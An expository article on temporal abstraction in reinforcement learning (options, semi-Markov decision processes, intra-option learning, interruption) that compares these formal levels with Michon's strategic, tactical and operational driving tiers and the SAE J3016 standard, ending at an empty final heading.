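# Temporal Abstraction as a Basis for Control Levels: Options, Semi-Markov Decision Processes, MAXQ and Feudal Reinforcement Learning

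## Decisions at several time scales and the three tiers of control

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn what to do from a numerical reward. In its simplest models, the agent makes a series of small choices that each last the same length of time. Temporal abstraction lets the agent also choose courses of action that last for many of these steps, so that "drive to the station" can be a single decision even though it involves many movements. Researchers have formalized this idea in several ways, including options, the MAXQ task hierarchy and feudal methods, in which one part of an agent sets goals for another. Each arranges decisions in levels. People who study drivers, and more recently people who build artificial agents, also divide decisions into levels, which they call strategic, tactical and operational, but it is not obvious that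 these are related to the levels in reinforcement learning.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the paper that gave options their name, describes the choices involved in a trip to a distant city, from the broadest to the most detailed. The traveller first weighs the benefits of going against the expense, then decides whether to fly or drive and whether to take a taxi or arrange a ride. Calling the taxi means finding a telephone and dialling each digit, and lifting the receiver takes a series of muscle contractions. If the traveller drives instead, the most detailed action is turning the steering wheel by hand.

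Almost anyone would agree that whether to go, which road to take and how far to turn the wheel are different kinds of decision, but it is harder to say what makes them different. Although they last for different lengths of time, duration is continuous, and these three examples don't show where to divide it. Sutton and colleagues refer to "multiple overlapping time scales" without saying how many there are.

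### Michon's three tiers

The best-known division into three tiers comes from traffic psychology. John Michon, a psychologist at the University of Groningen, set it out in a 1985 review of driver models, which later authors usually cite. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip, such as whether to make it, how to travel and which route to take. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking or accepting a gap. Operational decisions concern the use of the steering wheel and pedals. Michon called the three "levels", but reinforcement learning uses that word for any layer in a formal hierarchy, so "tier" is less ambiguous here.

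The division predates 1985. Kuiken and Heijer (1995), in *Driver support systems and traffic safety*, a report for the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, trace it to work by Michon in 1971 and by Janssen in 1979. Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, already describe the driving task as "conventionally divided" this way.

Each tier has a time scale attached. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020), which applies reinforcement learning to lane changes, lays them out like this:

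| Tier | Time scale | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Minutes or hours | Route planning, choice of transport |
| Tactical | Seconds | Turns, lane changes, stops |
| Operational | Hundreds of milliseconds | Steering, pedals, gears |

Other summaries of Michon agree on the middle row but differ on the top and bottom rows. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023) gives the operational time constant as "milliseconds", which could be a hundred times shorter. For the top row, *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) gives "longer intervals" or decisions made before driving. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, a study of drivers with mild brain injuries, also places strategic decisions before driving. "Before driving" is a position in a sequence rather than a duration, so a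 decision to change the route halfway through a trip fits "longer intervals" but not "before driving".

It is also unclear whether the time scale refers to the time available for making a decision or the time the decision stays in force. The two measures often place a decision in the same tier, but they differ at a motorway exit, where the driver has perhaps three seconds to make a choice that determines the route for the next hour. Taking the exit is tactical by the first measure and strategic by the second. The examples in the table do not resolve this, because taking the exit is both a turn and a piece of route planning.

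Time may not be the right variable for separating the tiers. Kuiken and Heijer note that the three tiers closely parallel a scheme by Rasmussen, who distinguished highly practised routines (skill-based behaviour), choosing the appropriate course of action (rule-based) and working out new ways of coping with a problem (knowledge-based). Rasmussen's categories differ in how far practice has made the performance automatic. The two schemes match well for a typical experienced driver on an unfamiliar trip, but not for a learner, who has to concentrate on every gear change, or for a commuter who has taken the same road every morning for ten years without thinking about it. Classifying by time scale makes the commuter's route strategic and the learner's gear change operational, whereas classifying by automaticity reverses their positions.

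### Where the driving standard draws its line

The three tiers came from psychology and are now part of the vocabulary of regulation through the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an engineering association, prepared it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 is the source of the familiar scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). That scale depends on the standard's definition of the dynamic driving task, which includes all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate a vehicle in traffic but excludes strategic functions "such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints".

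SAE International cites Michon's 1985 text for the three tiers and labels six subtasks of driving. Steering is operational, and so is accelerating and braking. Planning manoeuvres is tactical, as is making the car conspicuous with lights, horn or signals. Monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects and events are each both operational and tactical. The boundary between these two tiers still helps distinguish levels of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system performs some or all of the inner, operational loop, and from Level 3 upwards it also performs the tactical loop.

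The committee excluded the strategic tier, which covers whether, when and where to go and how to get there, because it considers these decisions "user-determined aspects of the broader driving task". It did not appeal to duration, and it excludes these decisions even when navigation software does part of the work. In a driverless ride-hailing fleet, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, but those choices still serve purposes that a user has defined, in this case a dispatcher or a dispatching company. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) draws the same boundary, assigning strategic tasks to the user and the other two tiers to the machine.

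So the upper boundary in J3016 separates the decisions of one party from those of another. This suits the standard, since one of its stated purposes is to clarify what role, if any, a human driver has while the automation is engaged. Michon's boundary is based on time scale, so the two schemes can classify the same decision differently. A passenger who says "left here, please" has picked a waypoint, which is a strategic decision by the standard's reasoning but not by Michon's time scales, because the turn is only a few seconds away.

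Texts also differ on which tier a given decision belongs to. Michon and Kuiken illustrate the three tiers with a navigation system, a collision avoidance system, and controls for speed and heading, which puts avoiding collisions in the middle tier. But SAE International counts swerving or braking for a sudden obstacle as operational. The difference may be how sudden the hazard is, but neither text gives a threshold. Selecting an appropriate speed is tactical in J3016, while *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), summarizing Michon, includes general speed choice in the strategic plan along with the route. SAE International warns that the three words may have different meanings in other contexts.

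Despite this, the division remains in use. SAE International's September 2026 revision of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* still defines its scope by the dynamic driving task. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, describes excluding strategic functions from that task as the current consensus.

### From drivers to artificial agents

The terms came to be used for artificial agents through attempts to build an artificial driver. In 1987 Michon proposed developing the intelligence for a robot that could pass its driving test in the year 2000, a plan that Michon and Kuiken later called "somewhat exalted and farfetched". The funded project was more modest, an electronic co-driver that would warn and advise the human driver. It still needed a model of the driver formal enough for a machine to use. The three tiers already existed, so the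 project used them to organise the design.

Designers of automated vehicles then built similar software stacks. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* compares Michon's three tiers with an architecture of four modules, in which a route planner feeds a behaviour planner, which sets up manoeuvres for a trajectory planner, which passes a trajectory to the controller. Stolz's lecture slides *Automated Driving* (2020) show five layers and use the names "strategic" and "tactical" only for the top two. Tanida and Pöppel's model of human drivers keeps a strategic level but has separate "tactical" and "manoeuvre" levels below it, which Michon treats as one.

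*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) again uses three levels but sorts them by cognitive and interactive complexity: sensorimotor, egocentric and social-cognitive. A two-second negotiation with another driver at a junction would presumably rank above an hour of driving on an empty motorway. The three names also seem to fit software agents that choose a project, pick the next task and type a command, though this may only show that the names easily fit anything.

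### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning starts from a model with no tiers, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP describes an agent that acts at regular intervals, the base time steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ At each step the agent observes its situation, the state $s$, and picks a primitive action $a$, which lasts exactly one step. The environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a next state $s'$. The model consists of the probability $p^a_{ss'}$ of each next state and the expected reward $r^a_s$. "Markov" means that both depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that treating a problem as an MDP also assumes that what the agent observes reveals the whole state of the environment. A driver whose view is blocked by a lorry, for example, does not observe the whole state.

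A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. To compare policies Sutton and colleagues use the value function, the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = E\{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, \pi\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much.

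The sum looks endless, but it has a useful property. The value of a state equals the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy this gives the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r^a_s + \gamma \sum_{s'} p^a_{ss'} V^*(s') \Big]$$

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. The quantity in brackets is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the worth of taking action $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards.

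We can apply the equation to an invented case in which a driver near the end of a trip is stuck behind a lorry and the base time step is one minute.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind lorry | Follow | 0 | Clear road with probability 0.2, otherwise still behind |
| Behind lorry | Overtake | −1 (strain and risk) | Clear road |
| Clear road | Drive on | 10 | Arrived (the episode ends) |

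Let $\gamma = 0.9$. From the clear road the driver collects 10 and stops, so $V^*(\text{clear}) = 10$. Behind the lorry, overtaking has value $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, while following for one minute and then behaving optimally has value $0.9 \times (0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 8) = 7.56$. Overtaking is therefore optimal, and $V^*(\text{behind}) = 8$. A driver who always follows gets only about 6.43, the solution of $V = 0.9 \times (2 + 0.8V)$.

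Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 makes the driver more patient. Overtaking is then worth 8.9 and always following is worth about 9.52, so waiting for the lorry to turn off becomes the better choice. The discount factor sets how much the distant future counts in a choice. It does not sort choices into kinds, because the same $\gamma$ applies to every decision in the model.

The modeller decides which actions sit at the bottom of the hierarchy. Overtaking is a primitive action here only because the step is a minute long. With a step of one second, the same manoeuvre becomes a long sequence of steering and pedal movements, and a discount of 0.9 per minute becomes about 0.998 per second. Sutton and colleagues give muscle twitches and joint torques as examples of primitive actions, and by that standard even turning the wheel is a composite. They add in a footnote that actions in the base model could also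 vary in length, with only technical changes to the theory.

The steps can also be made longer. If each step lasts a year and the states are renamed "stuck in a dull job", "free to move" and "settled", with every number in the table unchanged, the values are still 8 and 10, and the best policy is still to leave at once despite the penalty. The MDP is formally the same whether it describes a manoeuvre or a career.

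### Two kinds of criterion

That example is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive the tiers from the mathematics. Such a person wants a principled criterion, which would place any decision of any agent in a tier, given a description of the agent and its situation, without anyone labelling the decision beforehand. A relative criterion only ranks decisions within a single agent, and does not establish whether the top decisions of two agents are of the same kind.

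A relative criterion is enough for many purposes. An engineer who needs to know which module instructs which does not need to know whether the upper one counts as strategic. Much of the driving literature can also be read as using a relative criterion. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* describes the upper tier as encompassing the lower in time scale and influencing it, and both are relations between decisions. Reinforcement learning can make such relations exact. An option, for instance, contains the primitive actions it unfolds into and has a definite start and end. Whether these exact relations ever produce three tiers can be tested.

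A relative criterion becomes ambiguous when a decision involves two agents. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software assigns a destination to one of its five hundred cars every few seconds. The destination is the highest-level decision within the car, but within the dispatching system the assignment is routine and ranks far below decisions about which districts to serve. A relative criterion supports both rankings and provides no way to choose between them. A principled criterion would have to give a single ranking or specify which feature of the two agents makes the tiers differ.

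This matters most for rules about who decides what. J3016 can reserve strategic decisions for the user because it covers only driving and lists what counts as strategic there. A rule that reserved strategic decisions for people across software agents in general would have no such list and would need a criterion instead. If the criterion were merely relative, a designer could comply by adding a new top level and putting a person in charge of it, with very little to decide. Every decision below would drop a rank, and the agent would still make all of them.

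## Options and semi-Markov decision processes

Every action in an MDP lasts exactly one base time step, so an MDP is an awkward model for longer-lasting decisions, such as a cashier's decision to serve the next customer, whose duration depends on the customer. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is an MDP whose actions may take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues built options on the existing theory of SMDPs.

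### Actions that take varying amounts of time

Like an MDP, an SMDP has a set of states and a set of actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it also has the expected discounted sum of rewards during the action, $R(s,a)$, and a joint probability $P(s',\tau \mid s,a)$ that the action ends in state $s'$ after a time $\tau$. The probability is joint because the end state and the duration may depend on each other. For example, a driver who reaches the station in ten minutes probably took the main road to the front entrance, while one who takes twenty is more likely to be at the back.

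Poupart (2018), in lecture slides for a course at the University of Waterloo, gives the example of serving two queues, one for customer service and one for the till. The state is the number of people in each queue, and the action is the choice of which queue to serve next. The reward is the expected revenue from each customer minus the expected cost of keeping people waiting. The Bellman equation for such a problem is

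$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s',\tau} P(s',\tau \mid s,a)\, \gamma^{\tau}\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

This equation differs from the MDP version only in raising the discount to the power of the action's duration, $\tau$. If $\tau$ is always 1, the two equations are the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of everything after a ten-step action is multiplied by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$.

The process is called "semi-Markov" because the present state is guaranteed to contain everything that bears on the future only when a new decision is due. During an action, the future may also depend on how much time has passed. For example, how much longer a customer will take can depend on how long the customer has already taken.

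We can redescribe the driver stuck behind a lorry as an SMDP. Instead of following for one minute and then reconsidering, the driver now has the action "follow until the road clears". The road clears with probability 0.2 each minute, so the action lasts $k$ minutes with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^{k-1}$, or five minutes on average. The clear road is worth 10, which gives the action a value of

$$10 \times \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.2 \times 0.8^{k-1} \times 0.9^{k} = 10 \times 0.643 = 6.43$$

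This matches the MDP's figure for a driver who always follows, so overtaking, at 8, is still the better choice.

In SMDP theory, however, "follow until the road clears" is an indivisible unit, so it cannot be examined or changed in terms of its smaller actions. Sutton and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of the earlier work. They wanted to reason about longer courses of action without discarding the underlying MDP.

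### The three parts of an option

An option is a course of action with three components, written $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking primitive action $a$ in state $s$ while the option is running.
- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on arrival in state $s$.

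In an option for opening a door, the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The option terminates when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same triple of initiation set, policy and termination condition, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most widely used formalism for temporally extended actions.

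The agent also needs a rule for choosing among options, the policy over options $\mu(s,o)$. Execution then goes as follows:

1. In state $s_t$, the agent uses $\mu$ to pick an option $o$ whose initiation set contains $s_t$.
2. It draws a primitive action $a_t$ from the option's policy $\pi(s_t, \cdot)$.
3. The environment returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$.
4. With probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$ the option terminates. Otherwise the agent draws its next action from $\pi(s_{t+1}, \cdot)$ and carries on from step 3, without consulting $\mu$.
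5. When the option terminates, after $k$ steps in all, the agent uses $\mu$ to pick another option in state $s_{t+k}$.

The termination condition first applies after the first action, so every option lasts at least one step. An option also ends if the episode ends.

The initiation set $I$ and the termination condition $\beta$ can save a designer a good deal of work. Suppose a robot has a hand-written routine for docking with its battery charger that only works when the charger is in sight. The designer can let $I$ be the states in which the charger is visible and set $\beta$ to 1 when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger, since an option can terminate without succeeding. The routine then needs no instructions for any other situation.

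A primitive action is also an option. The option for action $a$ can start wherever $a$ is available, always selects $a$, and has $\beta(s) = 1$ everywhere, so it lasts exactly one step.

### Options that depend on history

The options described so far are Markov options, in which the choice of action and the decision to stop depend only on the current state. A Markov option cannot time out after ten steps, because the state generally does not record how long the option has been running. To allow for timeouts, Sutton and colleagues define semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but not on earlier events.

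Precup, Sutton and Singh list several ways an option might end in *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*. It can stop after a fixed number of steps or within a window, such as 10 to 15 steps. The most useful case in practice is stopping at a critical event whose timing is unknown in advance, such as having an object in hand. An option may also never end, in which case it is an ordinary policy.

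An option can require memory even without a timeout. If the agent follows option $a$ until it terminates and then follows option $b$, the sequence is also an option, written $ab$. It is generally semi-Markov even when $a$ and $b$ are both Markov, because the agent's action in a given state depends on whether $a$ has finished.

Unfolding every option into the primitive actions it produces gives the flat policy, which describes the agent's behaviour as a whole. If any option lasts more than one step, the flat policy is also usually not Markov. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down. When a robot has its hand around a cup resting on a table, it should lift if it is picking the cup up and let go if it is putting the cup down. Someone who knew only the positions of the hand and the cup could not predict which it would do.

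The missing information is which option is running. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as part of the agent's memory, which, together with the state, determines the probabilities of the next action. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) builds on a similar model, in which the current option is a hidden variable that depends on the current state and the previous option. The paper cites a proof that this model is equivalent to the SMDP version.

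In this formalism, a higher-level decision is a remembered item that changes how the agent acts in a given state until the item expires. This definition fits a strategic decision, such as where to drive, and a decision to overtake equally well. A driver on the way to work turns left at a junction where the same driver would turn right on the way to the airport. A driver who has begun to overtake steers differently for the next few seconds from one who has not.

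### Why an MDP with options is an SMDP

For any MDP and any set of options defined on it, the decision process that selects only among those options, and executes each one to termination, is an SMDP. Sutton and colleagues summarize this theorem as "MDP + Options = SMDP".

They prove it by checking that every component of an SMDP is present. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. The MDP's probabilities, together with the option's policy and termination condition, determine how much reward the agent can expect while the option runs, where the option will end and how long it will take. These quantities depend only on the option and the state in which it started, because the MDP is Markov and a semi-Markov option does not depend on anything that happened before it started. In a 1998 version of the paper, Sutton and colleagues say that the theorem is "not really a result,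 but a simple observation" that follows almost directly from the definitions. They credit Ronald Parr with a detailed proof of a very similar result.

The theorem lets any agent with options use existing SMDP methods for planning and learning, along with their convergence guarantees. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) adds that options may reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions.

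Treating an MDP with options as a semi-Markov decision process requires that the set of options stay fixed and that the agent run each option to its end. Interruption, in which the agent stops an option before it terminates, breaks the second condition. This is one reason Klissarov and colleagues mostly use an MDP formulation instead.

However, the theorem does not require the options to be sensible. A set may contain both "turn around twice, then stop" and "drive to the station".

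### What a planner knows about an option

To plan with options, an agent needs to predict their consequences. Sutton and colleagues use what they call a multi-time model, which has two parts. The first is the expected discounted reward while the option runs:

$$r^o_s = E\{ r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \}$$

Here the option $o$ starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and ends $k$ steps later, where $k$ may be random. The second part is a weight for each state in which the option might end:

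$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s',k)\, \gamma^k$$

The quantity $p(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. The weight $p^o_{ss'}$ shrinks as the arrival gets later, so it is not a probability.

For instance, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an option always ends in the same state, after either 4 or 6 steps with equal chance. The weight on that state is $0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.9^6 = 0.594$. An option that always took 5 steps would have a weight of 0.590. Both take 5 steps on average, but the uncertain option is worth slightly more because arriving a step early raises the weight by more than arriving a step late lowers it.

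With these models, the Bellman equation for a set of options $O$ no longer contains any explicit reference to time:

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \Big[ r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\, V^*_O(s') \Big]$$

$O_s$ is the set of options that may start in $s$. Durations still affect the result, but only through the expected reward $r^o_s$, which combines them with the size of the rewards along the way, and the weights, which combine them with probabilities. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9. One option always reaches a target in exactly 10 steps, while a one-step action reaches it with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.387$ and otherwise ends in a worthless terminal state. The option gives the target a weight of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$, and the action gives it the same weight, $0.9 \times 0.9^9$. If neither earns any reward on the way and the target is worth 10, both are worth about 3.49.

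| Course of action | Average duration (steps) | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 4 or 6 steps, equally likely | 5 | 0.594 |
| Arrives after exactly 10 steps | 10 | 0.349 |
| Arrives with probability 1/10 at each step | 10 | 0.474 |
| Arrives after 1 step with probability 0.387, otherwise ends in a worthless state | 1 | 0.349 |

The third row bears on a common shortcut, which is to replace a timeout after $H$ steps with a constant termination probability of $1/H$ at each step. Klissarov and colleagues note that this keeps the option Markov and gives the same expected duration. But the table shows that options with the same expected duration can have quite different weights, in this case 0.474 and 0.349.

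So a planner cannot, in general, determine an option's duration from the part of the model that affects its choice. The terminal state's weight might help indicate the duration, if the model stores it. In the fourth row that weight would be 0.551, and the two weights would add up to 0.9, which suggests a single step. However, the Bellman equation multiplies the terminal weight by zero, so it never affects the plan.

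This makes it hard to derive Michon's tiers from the values an agent computes, because the planner cannot always distinguish a slow, certain course of action from a quick gamble. A classifier could use the durations, which the SMDP includes in its joint distribution of end state and time, but the agent can discard that information without planning any worse.

Precup and colleagues also prove that an agent with accurate models of two options can calculate an accurate model of doing one after the other. If the first option has a weight of 0.594 on a hallway, and the second always takes 10 steps from there to the exit, the combined option has a weight of $0.594 \times 0.349 = 0.207$ on the exit. Calculating the weight directly from the total durations of 14 and 16 steps gives the same answer. A similar rule covers a random choice between options. The agent can therefore build models of long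 courses of action from models of shorter ones, and the combined models always have the same form as the originals.

Accurate models are also what Precup and colleagues call "non-overpromising", meaning that the value calculated for taking an option and then behaving optimally never exceeds the true optimal value $V^*$.

### Learning option values from experience

An agent without a model can learn the values directly. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. SMDP Q-learning does the same for options, and makes its adjustment when an option terminates:

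$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the option, $k$ is the number of steps it took, $s'$ is the state in which it ended, and $\alpha$ is a step size that controls how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry currently values "follow until the road clears" at 6, knows that a clear road is worth 10, and uses $\alpha = 0.1$. If the road clears after three minutes, the discounted value of the clear road is $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, and the estimate rises to 6.129. If it takes ten minutes, the discounted value is 3.49, and the estimate falls to 5.749. Over many trips, with a suitably shrinking step size, the estimate converges to 6.43.

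### The four-room experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested planning and learning in a small grid divided into four rooms, with one-cell hallways between adjacent rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2/3. Otherwise the agent moves in one of the other three directions. It stays where it is if a wall blocks its move.

Each room has two exits, and each exit has an option that takes the agent there from anywhere in the room, making eight hallway options in total. An option follows a shortest path to its hallway while minimizing the chance of entering the other one, and it terminates as soon as the agent leaves the room.

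The planner used value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly recalculates all the values from the Bellman equation. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, other moves earned nothing, and the discount was 0.9. At the start, only the goal had its correct value.

In the first test the goal was one of the hallways. With primitive actions alone, accurate values spread outwards by one cell per iteration, so after two iterations most states still had a value of zero. With the hallway options alone, all the states in the two adjacent rooms had accurate values after one iteration, and all the states in the grid did after the second. The values still changed slightly after that, but the planner already had an optimal policy. Each iteration also took less computation, because the planner compared two hallway options in each state instead of four primitive actions,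 and each option had fewer possible outcomes.

This was a favourable case, as the authors acknowledge, because the goal was at a place where some of the options ended. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could not completely solve this problem, since they only take the agent to hallways. With primitive actions and hallway options together, accurate values spread cell by cell for two iterations until they reached the first hallway, and then room by room. By the fourth iteration, the planner had closely approximated the values everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only states within three steps of the goal would have had non-zero values by then.

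Precup and colleagues offer some evidence that options can help even when nobody has chosen them to match the walls. In a grid without rooms, they gave the agent options for travelling to four randomly chosen locations and averaged the results over all possible goals. Planning converged considerably faster than with primitive actions alone, although each iteration took slightly more computation.

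The learning results were similar. Agents using SMDP Q-learning reached the goal much faster when they had hallway options, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could do no better than move back and forth between hallways until it happened to land on the goal.

With any restricted set of options, the best value the agent can achieve, $V^*_O$, may be lower than $V^*$. Adding options to the full set of primitive actions does not raise $V^*$, because primitive actions can already produce the best possible behaviour. Options can speed up planning and learning, but they can also slow them down. Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which extra options could slow value iteration if the initial values were too optimistic. Those values need to come down, but each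 iteration takes the maximum over all available actions and options, so an extra option can keep an estimate high but never lower it. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

The speed gains are evidence that options are useful for computation, but weaker evidence that rooms and cells involve different kinds of decision. In the combined experiments, the same rule was used to choose between moving one cell left and walking all the way to a hallway, so both were decisions at the same level despite their different durations.

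### Learning from inside an option

SMDP Q-learning uses experience somewhat inefficiently because it learns nothing until an option terminates, and then learns only about that option. An agent with access to its options' policies can learn more from the same experience. If it moves left in a state where the option for the western hallway would also have moved left, it can learn about that option from the step, even if it was not following it.

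This is the idea of intra-option learning. After each primitive action, the agent updates every option that would have chosen the same action:

$$Q(s_t,o) \leftarrow Q(s_t,o) + \alpha \Big[ r_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(s_{t+1},o) - Q(s_t,o) \Big]$$

$$U(s,o) = (1-\beta(s))\,Q(s,o) + \beta(s) \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$$

The term $U(s,o)$ is the value of arriving in state $s$ with option $o$ in progress. The option continues with probability $1-\beta(s)$, and otherwise the agent can pick the best available option.

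In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh tested intra-option learning in the four rooms with an agent that took only random primitive actions. SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about the eight hallway options because the agent never executed them, but the intra-option estimates approached the correct values for all eight. When they let the agent use the options, intra-option learning converged faster than both SMDP Q-learning and a variant that also updates the values of the primitive actions taken along the way. The same approach works for learning the multi-time models.

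Sutton and colleagues prove that the method converges for Markov options with deterministic policies, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A semi-Markov option, however, may have to run to completion before the agent can evaluate it. An option that calls other options is often semi-Markov, so adding levels can prevent the agent from using the method.

### What the framework leaves open

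Sutton and colleagues sought the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would handle temporal abstraction, and they deliberately left several things unsettled. They chose the word "option" as a single name for both primitive and extended actions. They say that their results hold "without committing to (or ruling out) any particular approach" to hierarchy. They also do not explain where good options come from. In their experiments, the designers supplied either the options or the subgoals for learning them.

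For simplicity, the 1999 paper mostly uses two levels, a policy that selects options and options that select actions. In a footnote to the 1998 version, Sutton and colleagues observe that options could select other options, which would permit "arbitrary hierarchical structures". Precup and colleagues describe an option as behaving like a subroutine in a computer program. It can call a second option, which takes control until it completes. The first option then resumes from the current state and either terminates or makes another call. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise says that macro-actions can be composed of other macro-actions and can form hierarchies that correspond to different time scales.

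If every option runs to termination, nesting does rank options by duration along any single chain of calls, because an option lasts at least as long as any option it calls. It does not rank options across different chains. An option for travelling to work might call "drive to the ring road", which calls "overtake", which produces steering movements. The travel option might also directly select the primitive action of switching on the headlights. That action is at the same level as the drive to the ring road if levels are counted from the top, but at the same level as the steering if they are counted from the bottom. Klissarov and colleagues point out that in a hierarchy with several levels, how long a higher decision lasts depends on what happens at the levels below, so a higher level need not represent durations at all.

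Like the top of the hierarchy, the bottom is not fixed, because the base system may itself be an SMDP. The framework also does not restrict what the decisions are about. For example, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies the same triple to neural networks that route each input to a few of their many specialized parts.

The number of levels can change without changing the agent's behaviour. For any option $o$, a designer can define a new option that may start in the same states, immediately calls $o$, and terminates when $o$ does. The new option has the same expected reward and end-state weights as $o$, so an agent that selects it instead of $o$ will act the same way and earn the same return. Doing this once can turn a two-level agent into a three-level one, and repeating it adds more levels.

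## When to keep a decision and when to reconsider it

Commitment, meaning how long a decision binds the agent before the agent may revise it, is a more promising way to define a level than counting calls. If calls were counted, a designer could add a level just by wrapping one option inside another. Under the commitment definition, the wrapper would not count as a separate level, because it binds the agent for exactly as long as the option inside it. The definition also fits ordinary usage, since a choice of destination usually stands for the whole trip and a decision to overtake for a few seconds.

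But drivers can change their minds. Someone who takes the wrong motorway exit can rejoin at the next junction, and someone who has pulled out to overtake can drop back. How long a driver keeps to either decision depends on their rule for reconsidering it. The theory of semi-Markov decision processes assumes the simplest rule, which is to run every option to its end, but this is rarely the best rule.

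### The interruption theorem

An agent that has planned with options can compare two values while an option is running. Let $o$ be the current option, $s$ the current state and $h$ the history since the option began. The value of carrying on is $Q^\mu(h,o)$, the reward the agent can expect if it finishes $o$ and then follows its policy over options $\mu$. The value of choosing afresh is

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{q} \mu(s,q)\, Q^\mu(s,q)$$

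If $Q^\mu(h,o) < V^\mu(s)$, the agent would do better to stop now. Sutton and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take any MDP, any set of options and any Markov policy $\mu$ over them. Make a copy of each option that is identical except that it also ends at some or all of the points where the inequality holds. Let $\mu'$ choose each copy with the same probability as $\mu$ chose the original. Then:

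- $V^{\mu'}(s) \geq V^{\mu}(s)$ in every state.
- The inequality is strict in any state from which the agent has some chance of meeting one of the new stopping points.

The proof starts with a single option and compares a committed agent, which runs the original option to its end, with an interrupting agent, which runs the copy. Both follow $\mu$ afterwards. They behave identically, and so have the same expected return, unless they reach a new stopping point. From there, the committed agent's expected return is $Q^\mu(h,o)$, and the interrupting agent's is $V^\mu(s)$, which is larger. Using a copy once therefore never lowers the expected return. The same reasoning applies to each later option, and repeating the substitution indefinitely turns $\mu$ into $\mu'$.

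Suppose the driver behind the lorry can overtake only when the oncoming lane is empty. The driver's policy is to overtake if possible and otherwise to follow until the road clears. After a minute of following, the oncoming lane empties. Continuing to follow is still worth 6.43, but choosing again is worth 8 because the policy would now select overtaking, so interrupting gains 1.57.

The theorem compares the interrupted policy only with the same policy run without interruption, so the interrupted policy may still fall short of the best possible one. It also assumes that the values are correct and that comparing them takes no computation. Sutton and colleagues call interruption a "nearly free improvement" because checking for a better option takes far less computation than working out the values.

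### Cutting corners

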